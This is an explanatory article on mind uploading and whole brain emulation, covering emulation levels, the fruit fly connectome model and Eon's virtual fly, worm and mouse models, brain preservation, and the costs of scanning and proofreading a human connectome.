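# Mind uploading and the beliefs and values of posthuman minds

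## What is mind uploading?

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy a particular person's brain into a computer closely enough that the copy thinks as the person did. Nobody has done it. The usual plan is to scan the brain in very fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer that gives it senses and a physical or virtual body. The word "upload" can refer to either the copy or the act of making it.

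The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened uploading to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, an engineer who knew how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours could rebuild the brain in software without knowing how it produces thought.

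### Where the idea came from

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) traces the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people gradually replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts, with no break in consciousness. The idea had appeared in science fiction by the 1950s. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon replacing clumps of about 100 nerve cells with software, a scene he retold in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Hanson then examined the economics, asking what happens to wages and population once workers can copy themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report grew out of a workshop held in Oxford the year before and set out the technical requirements for brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of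 people working directly on brain emulation at under 500 worldwide, with meaningful progress so far only in small animals such as worms and flies.

### What there is to copy

A human brain contains roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along another fibre, the axon. An axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated about 5,000 synapses per neuron, or some 500 trillion in total. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

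A map of the brain's connections, called a connectome, shows the brain at one moment, but synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and some grow or disappear. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. An upload would therefore need the map and the biological rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. Without those rules, an upload with a perfect connectome might remember its childhood but be unable to form lasting new memories.

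### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two ways a computer model can match a brain. A *simulation* matches the brain's outputs, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing their internal causes. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine's low-level operations.

Their formal version is short. Describe a system by an internal state x, a rule f that updates the state at each step given the inputs I, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

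x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is matched to its counterpart in the original.

Brains probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny error in the model's starting state grows until its behavior no longer matches the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would behave in a way the original might have, even though its exact behavior would differ.

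Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and specify that an emulation reproduces causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". They give the example of a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, trained on a person's diary. The model learns the diary's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory from its copied synapses, or report that it had none.

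The program fails here because a diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of its writer's brain. More recording would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a device logging a person's experiences and actions for a whole lifetime would yield under 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible connections, and specifying which connections exist would alone take many bits for each one. The gap matters for any question about posthuman minds, because such minds would live in situations that no diary covers.

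An emulation can have the right kind of internal workings and still reproduce the person inaccurately. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured by how well the model predicts a real brain.

### How much detail is enough?

Nearly all proposals for mind uploading assume that a brain can be emulated without tracking every atom. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the larger and slower events do not depend on the details of the smaller and faster ones. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following individual atoms, for example, but nobody can predict the large flows in turbulent water without modelling the small ones too. If brains resemble turbulence at every level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

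The roadmap's ladder of eleven candidate levels adapts one that John Fiala, a participant, introduced at the Oxford workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, joined in the pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
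| 4 | Spiking neural network | Spikes, and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment of the cell |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
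| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Moving down the ladder reduces how much a modeller needs to understand but increases the data she needs. At level 1, she would need to know what the person's mental processes contain and how they work, which nobody knows. At level 10, basic mechanics would provide much of the understanding she needs, but she would also need the position of every molecule and a computer powerful enough to simulate them.

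In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that something coarser would do, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute to its computing would probably require level 6 or deeper. The participants thought that a scanner would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) to build a model at levels 4 to 6.

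That poll records what well-informed people guessed in 2007, and later work has not settled the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still list hormones, the brain's non-neuronal glial cells and direct electrical links between neurons among the things that might be necessary, and they expect that only experiments can settle the question.

### Three ways to upload a brain

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes destructive, gradual and nondestructive procedures. Many people expect destructive uploading to come first. A technician would freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. Laboratories already do this kind of mapping on small pieces of tissue and on the brains of small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often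 tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

In gradual uploading, the patient stays alive and awake. Chalmers imagines a microscopic device that attaches itself to one neuron, learns to mimic it, takes its place, and moves on to the next. Moravec (1989) gives the best-known version in *After Life*, adapted from his *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models them. The patient uses a button to switch between the living tissue and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process on the layer below, until the skull is empty, without ever interrupting the patient's train of thought.

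Nondestructive uploading, which would scan the brain and leave it working, faces severe obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom judged magnetic resonance imaging the only non-invasive method that could work even in principle, but concluded that it probably could not, because the drift of water molecules through living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres. The thinnest axons measure around 50 nanometres, about 150 times smaller. Living brains also move with each heartbeat, in cats by a tenth of a millimetre or more. Sandberg and Bostrom were little more optimistic about gradual replacement. It requires machinery that meshes with living, changing tissue at a scale below a micrometre, and anyone who had such machinery could scan a brain by taking it apart.

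The choice of procedure matters most to arguments about survival, since a nondestructive scan leaves two beings who both remember being the same person.

### Posthuman minds and superintelligence

An upload that ran at ordinary speed would at first be a human mind on unusual hardware, but it might later become posthuman. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. A person of average intelligence who stayed vigorous for 300 years would therefore qualify, and so perhaps would an upload with good backups. The term *posthuman mind* is narrower and refers to a mind that is descended from human minds and has capacities far beyond what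 any present human could reach.

In 1998, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* allows for a collective kind, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Uploads make this kind easier to picture because, as Bostrom observes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A large enough group of uploads acting together might count as a superintelligence even if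 no member were smarter than a gifted human.

### A chain of questions

Mind uploading raises five questions. Can anyone copy a brain? Would the copy be a mind, with experiences of its own? Would it be the same person as the original? Could it surpass us? And what would it then want and believe? The later questions depend on the earlier ones less than this order suggests.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several possible achievements. An *individual brain emulation* keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A *social role-fit emulation* can do that person's job and, at the limit, pass for the person among people who knew them. A *mind emulation* has conscious experience of the same kind as the original. A *personal identity emulation* continues the original person, so that it would be rational for someone about to be scanned to care about its future as their own. They argue that the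 achievements up to and including role-fit don't require strong metaphysical assumptions. Consciousness requires the further assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Identity is a separate question because, as Chalmers points out, a perfect twin could share all of a person's conscious states and still be someone else.

An emulation might reason, make plans and act on goals without having any conscious experience. Hanson noted that it would have to behave as if it had feelings, whether or not it did, because it behaves like the original. It could also become superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which deliberately leaves out consciousness. Someone who is certain that computers cannot feel, or that uploading is a form of suicide, still has reason to ask what such minds would do.

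The quality of the copy is harder to set aside, because without a working emulation there is nothing to be conscious or have goals. An emulation that almost works could be worse than one that fails completely. Hanson expected that most models that fell just short, by getting details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide.

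## Which brains have been emulated so far?

No group has yet emulated a whole brain, even a worm's, by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. A model at the emulation end of their scale also needs an accurate connectome, varied cell types, synapses that change with experience, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. They rated published models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. Researchers have built only partial models, and the best-tested one that covers a whole brain is of the adult fruit fly.

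### One neuron, worked by hand

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a fly connectome of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses into a running model. Each neuron in it is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It adds up incoming signals as a voltage, the voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and the neuron fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. Three lines describe it:

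dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g becomes g + w whenever a connected neuron fires

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input acting on it. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV) and the threshold is −45 mV. T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage follows the input, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the input fades. The connection strength w is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

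Suppose a resting neuron receives a spike from a neighbour that makes 100 excitatory synapses onto it. Its input g jumps to 27.5 mV. Over the next millisecond its voltage rises by about 27.5/20, or 1.4 mV, while g loses a fifth of its value. With no further input the voltage would peak a little above −48 mV after about nine milliseconds and then sink back, and the neuron would stay silent. A second spike from the same neighbour, five milliseconds after the first, changes the outcome:

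| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first spike arrives | 27.5 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 |
| 5, just before the second spike | 9.0 | −47.9 |
| 5, just after | 36.5 | −47.9 |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 |
| 8 | | past −45, so the neuron fires |

The voltage then drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The full model also delays the effect of each spike by 1.8 milliseconds.

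Every neuron in the model has the same constants, so neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The simulated fly cannot learn, because w never changes. The model falls just short of level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail, which includes the changing state of synapses.

### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier work except the 0.275 mV, which they set so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at roughly 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it activated MN9 in 1 run out of 100. Tuning the constant on the real wiring gave that wiring some advantage, but the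 gap is hard to explain unless the particular connections matter.

The more impressive results were ones the researchers did not know beforehand. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low salt, and earlier work had suggested that activating them attracts flies. In the model, they suppressed feeding, although strong sugar could override this. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in live flies and saw both effects. In a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Only the first group strongly activated that cell, both in the model and in real flies.

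The model's often quoted accuracy of 91% is the share of 164 predictions like these that agreed with experiments. Most of the 164 came from one screen, in which the team activated 106 cell types one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model's predictions were correct for 101 of them. But only 14 of the 106 produced extension, so always predicting no extension would have been 87% accurate. A better sign of the model's value is that 10 of the 11 cell types it predicted would trigger extension did so. Its accuracy on the predictions outside the screen was 84%.

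None of this measures how well a whole fly behaves. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says a virtual fly walks and grooms with "91% behavior accuracy", but no experiment supports that figure.

Some of the model's mistakes seem to come from what it leaves out. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another neuron that was suppressing the response. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that the model omits. The results also depend on the assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits. When the team assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

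### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work, is Eon's head of engineering.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the simulation behind the video. When virtual dust settles on an antenna, the software activates the antenna's touch neurons in the 2024 brain model and calculates how the brain responds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. If the grooming neurons are active, a controller moves the forelegs over the antenna, and a physics engine calculates the motion of the fly's body, which has 87 joints. After 15 milliseconds, the software passes the new sensory input back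 to the brain model and the loop repeats. Eon concedes that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a handful. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, sets forward speed. MN9 triggers feeding. The leg movements come from controllers that Eon adapted from an existing virtual body. These controllers had already learned to imitate walking flies. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine.

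Eon acknowledges that its simulated fly cannot learn and largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. A second model, of the fly's visual system, feeds activity into the brain model, but Eon calls that activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The staff set by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. Eon also says the demonstration does not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

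### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, a team at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd alternative, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton et al., 2026). They connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly. They randomly linked 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. To move the fly's six legs, they trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked very realistically.

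The field needs this kind of control experiment. To credit a behaviour to an animal's wiring, a researcher has to show that the wrong wiring fails to produce it. Here the wiring came from the wrong animal and the fly still walked, because the trained network could learn to make it walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggested that any random network joined to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

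The sphinx is an incomplete control. Brunton and colleagues asserted that a random network would have done as well as the worm's, but they did not test one, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to replace or shuffle the wiring. Another reviewer doubted that the result was meaningless, since worm circuits produce rhythms and fly walking depends on them. The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a bad model if they had not built it to be bad, a question that still has no general answer.

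Eon's fly also differs from the sphinx because Eon's staff linked its brain to its body by hand. This makes little difference for walking, since the leg movements don't come from the connectome, according to Eon. The feeding and grooming have better support, because the 2024 study had already tested those circuits against live flies, and the feeding circuit against shuffled wiring. An obvious next test would be to shuffle the brain model's wiring inside Eon's loop and see whether the fly still finds its food. Eon's account doesn't mention such a test.

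Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already balance and walk can turn even noisy commands into plausible steps, and so hide the brain model's errors. It adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. The glowing neurons in Eon's video belong to the visual model, while the other brain model does the steering.

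Carboncopies would judge an emulation of a fly by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task. An upload would also need the memories of one particular animal, and Eon's fly has none. Meeting these standards is much harder than reaching the food, which a simulation could also do.

### The rest of the fly's nervous system

Eon needed trained controllers partly because its brain model leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a fly's legs and plays a role like our spinal cord's. Two maps published in 2026 include both the brain and the cord. One appeared in *Nature* in June. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who helped make that map, compares earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat".

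The second map, published in September, covers a male fly. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Modellers can now follow a signal from the eyes to the legs, and could try replacing Eon's controllers with the fly's own circuits. They would still have to estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how each type of neuron responds, because the map records neither.

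### Forty years of worm wiring

A map of a brain's wiring can leave much about how the brain works unknown, as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986 after some 15 years of work, much of it tracing cells by hand on printed micrographs. The worms learn to seek out smells they have encountered with food, but no model yet captures their learning or faithfully reproduces their behaviour.

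Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons. Most of the worm's neurons probably send graded signals instead of spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Much of the signalling also bypasses synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring would suggest, partly because neurons release peptides that act on cells those neurons don't touch. No worm model yet includes these peptides.

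The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The virtual worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, so its brain and body form a closed loop. However, the model covers one behaviour and fewer than half of a worm's neurons, and its makers had fitted the network to the kind of activity it reproduces.

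Other researchers train neural networks to forecast the worm's activity without modeling its biology. One group pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict roughly 20 time steps ahead, with each step lasting about 0.7 seconds. From the rate of improvement, they estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Fish and mice

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film activity across most of its brain using a protein that glows when a neuron becomes active. The ZAPBench dataset (2025) records more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours, while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. Models trained on this dataset can predict the next moment of activity fairly well, but they are less accurate further ahead and in conditions missing from their training data. The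 models don't include the fish's body or what it sees.

Two other projects start from the fish's circuits. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons in part of a single fish's brainstem and used the connections to build a simple model that correctly predicted how different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team built simZFish, a virtual fish that swims against a current to hold its place, using a simplified circuit inferred from recordings. A robot running the same circuit could hold its position in moving water by sight alone. The brainstem model is better evidence on whether a scan could be enough, because its predictions come from wiring, while simZFish depends on recordings of the circuit behind the behaviour.

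A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, far too many for a whole-brain wiring map at present. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. With activity and wiring from the same animal, researchers can test how well one predicts the other. But software made most of this map, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of its axons.

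Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of this kind to train a deep neural network that predicts how individual neurons respond to videos the mouse has never seen. They trained a shared core on eight mice and could then fit it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. The network is very useful for trying out experiments in software, but it is a simulation of the mouse's cortex rather than an emulation.

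The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists as divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work. This doubt is more serious for emulation, because a model that predicts a neuron's response to films may be unable to predict what happens when the animal learns something or suffers an injury.

The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million rat cortical neurons in great biological detail. It had no connectome of that tissue, so its software joined neurons where their branches came close together and then removed connections until the totals matched real measurements. The model reproduced several laboratory results. But different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce similar overall activity, so reproducing those results does not show that the model's properties are correct.

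### Models the size of a human brain

Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A Japanese team simulated a cerebellum (a brain region that helps coordinate movement) with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on nearly 83,000 computing nodes. The Digital Twin Brain, a Chinese project, later simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, but its 47.8 trillion synapses were less than a third of the estimated number in the neocortex alone.

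These runs test computers more than they test theories of the brain. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a human brain, so the simulated wiring is generic. In the cerebellum model, for example, neurons connect at random with a probability that depends on distance. Such a model has the right number of neurons but contains no particular person's memories.

Researchers have also modelled the brains of particular people, but in much less detail. *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* ("Nearly seven thousand 'digital twin brains' built"), by the journalist 张 (2026), describes a study in which an international team modelled the brains of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 connected regions, which each stand for many millions of neurons. The team adjusted the model until its output resembled a scan of that person's brain at rest. The models differed between healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, which may make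 them useful in medicine, but the team has yet to test whether they can predict how a person will change over time.

Stanford has announced a more ambitious project, also called a "digital twin". According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, but there are still doubts about whether this is feasible.

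### The recording that nobody has made

No group has yet recorded every neuron and every spike in any whole brain. In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues used a slightly lower standard, more than 90% of neurons recorded at once with single spikes visible, and found that no one had met it in any species. The table shows how much more complete the wiring maps were than the recordings. The fly's neuron count comes from the September 2026 map, and the other figures come from the review.

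| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | Complete | About half, 1.7 times a second |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, with nerve cord | Complete | Upper third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80%, once a second |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million, twice a second |
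| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 100, every spike |

When a recording takes one frame a second, a neuron can fire dozens of times between frames. Faster methods that track voltage directly have recorded 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at more than 200 frames a second, but that is at most a third of the brain, and the data come from one fish.

This limits how researchers can test an emulation. A model can match slow, partial recordings for the wrong reasons, and the comparison Carboncopies asks for requires data on the real brain's activity. Researchers can partly compensate, as Shiu and colleagues did, by switching neurons on and off and checking whether the model responds as the animal does.

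Better microscopes may eventually close the gap in worms, flies and fish, but mouse brain tissue scatters light, so single cells blur beyond a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone emulating a mouse will have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned from small animals in which researchers can measure the neurons' behaviour too.

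## What would a human emulation take, and when?

To emulate a particular person, we would have to preserve the brain before it decayed, scan it finely enough to find every synapse, learn the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience, and have a computer able to run the result. Enough money and equipment could probably solve the scanning and computing problems, but the update rules are an unsolved scientific problem, and nobody knows how big it is.

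### Preserving the brain

Brain cells start to break down once blood stops flowing, and scanning a human brain would take far longer than the cells last. The leading way to stop the decay is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump an aldehyde, a chemical that links proteins together and locks them in place, through the blood vessels. They then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain for storage. No present technology can undo the links, so the brain can't be made to work again, but it can still be scanned.

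*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best test of this method, a prize contest. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered a cash prize for preserving the fine structure of an entire brain in a form likely to last a century. Judges took samples from all over the brain, including any area that looked damaged, and used an electron microscope to check that they could trace nerve fibres from their synapses without a break. A team from the company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018.

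As of mid-2025, nobody had shown the same quality across a human brain. Human brains are bigger, and technicians cannot legally start until a doctor has declared the person dead, by which time the damage has begun. McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in the field how long after the heart stops it would take for 95% of synapses to become untraceable, assuming prompt cooling. Most put the 50% point between three hours and five days.

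The method demonstrably preserves the wiring and the shapes and positions of the glial cells. Researchers expect it to keep most proteins and other large molecules roughly where they were. It loses all electrical activity and the chemical gradients that drive that activity. There is good evidence that long-term memories can survive this loss. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that patients keep their old memories after operations that cool the body and stop the circulation, which can halt the brain's electrical activity. Drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a memory while it forms, but do not affect recall if given six or more days later.

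Cooling mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, makes the tiny spines that carry many of their synapses disappear. The spines grow back in the same places when the neurons warm up. Something other than the spines must therefore record where they belong, and a preserved brain would need to retain that too.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much information a preserved brain contains. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them in 2024, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths. But only 45.6% agreed that anyone could, in theory, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed. The median estimate was a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. Few respondents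 gave an estimate near the median, and most answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

Doctors seem more sceptical. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 27.9% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible. The question covered revival by any means, so the answers are only a rough guide to what doctors think of emulation.

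### Two ways to scan

Electron microscopes produced nearly all existing wiring maps. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, which enlarges the brain tissue before imaging it. Technicians embed a slice of tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in diapers, then add water, which makes the gel swell and stretch the tissue evenly in every direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, but if the tissue has swollen 16-fold, 250 nanometres under the lens corresponds to about 16 nanometres in the original brain. LICONN, an expansion method from 2025, achieves about 20 nanometres in practice, which is enough to trace every neuron in a small block of mouse cortex.

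The table compares LICONN with electron microscopy, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The yearly volumes assume that one machine runs day and night.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail across the image | Under 10 nm | About 20 nm |
| Detail in depth | Set by the thickness of each layer, 5 to 100 nm | About 50 nm |
| Tissue scanned per machine per year | About 6 mm³ | About 1.3 mm³ |
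| Equipment | Specialised, $0.5 million to $10 million each | A standard light microscope |
| Molecules at the synapse | Almost none | Selected proteins |

The last row may matter most. How strongly a neuron reacts to a signal depends on which receptor proteins sit at the synapse and which ion channels sit in the neuron's membrane. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, but a modeller can't learn everything from size that they could from the receptors.

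Researchers can stain expanded tissue with fluorescent antibodies that each bind to one kind of protein. By staining, photographing and washing the same piece repeatedly, they have located more than 20 proteins in one specimen of mouse brain. LICONN can also reveal some of the direct electrical links between cells, which electron microscopes usually miss. But if an accurate emulation requires locating hundreds of proteins, each further round of staining will add time and cost.

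LICONN is slow mainly because it uses an ordinary microscope. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records about 56 times as many image points per second and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. The more hopeful estimates for a human brain depend on combining LICONN's fine detail with ExA-SPIM's speed, which nobody has done yet.

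No one has scanned a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to map its synapses, so all estimates of the time required are projections. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years, but elsewhere in the same report they suggest 40 to 50 machines for five years, about three times as much machine time. The largest current projects aim to cover 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Even on the lower projection, scanning a human brain would take one of these microscopes about 190,000 years, or 19,000 of them a decade.

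### Trillions or billions?

Estimates of the cost of mapping a human connectome differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mostly depending on whether people or software check the tracing.

Tracing is difficult because small errors have large effects. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software loses track of it in any one of them, it may leave the rest of the axon unattached or attach it to the wrong neuron. People then have to find and correct the mistake, which is called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading just the local axon branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. Proofreading took over 3.5 hours per neuron in the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million people working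 full time for a year.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons breaks down a 2023 cost estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreading is therefore at least 95% of the total, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, counting every stage of the process, down from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm connectome. The table applies the zebrafish price to the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

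| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one human connectome |
|---|---|
| $100 per neuron, all stages | $8.6 trillion |
| The same, without the 95% spent on proofreading | $430 billion |
| Schons's estimate, with proofreading automated | About $100 billion |
| Fast expansion microscopes only | $3 billion to $4 billion |

The bottom row is calculated from LICONN's present speed, at which a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 890,000 years of microscope time. A machine 56 times faster would need 16,000 years, so 16,000 such machines could finish in one year. An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

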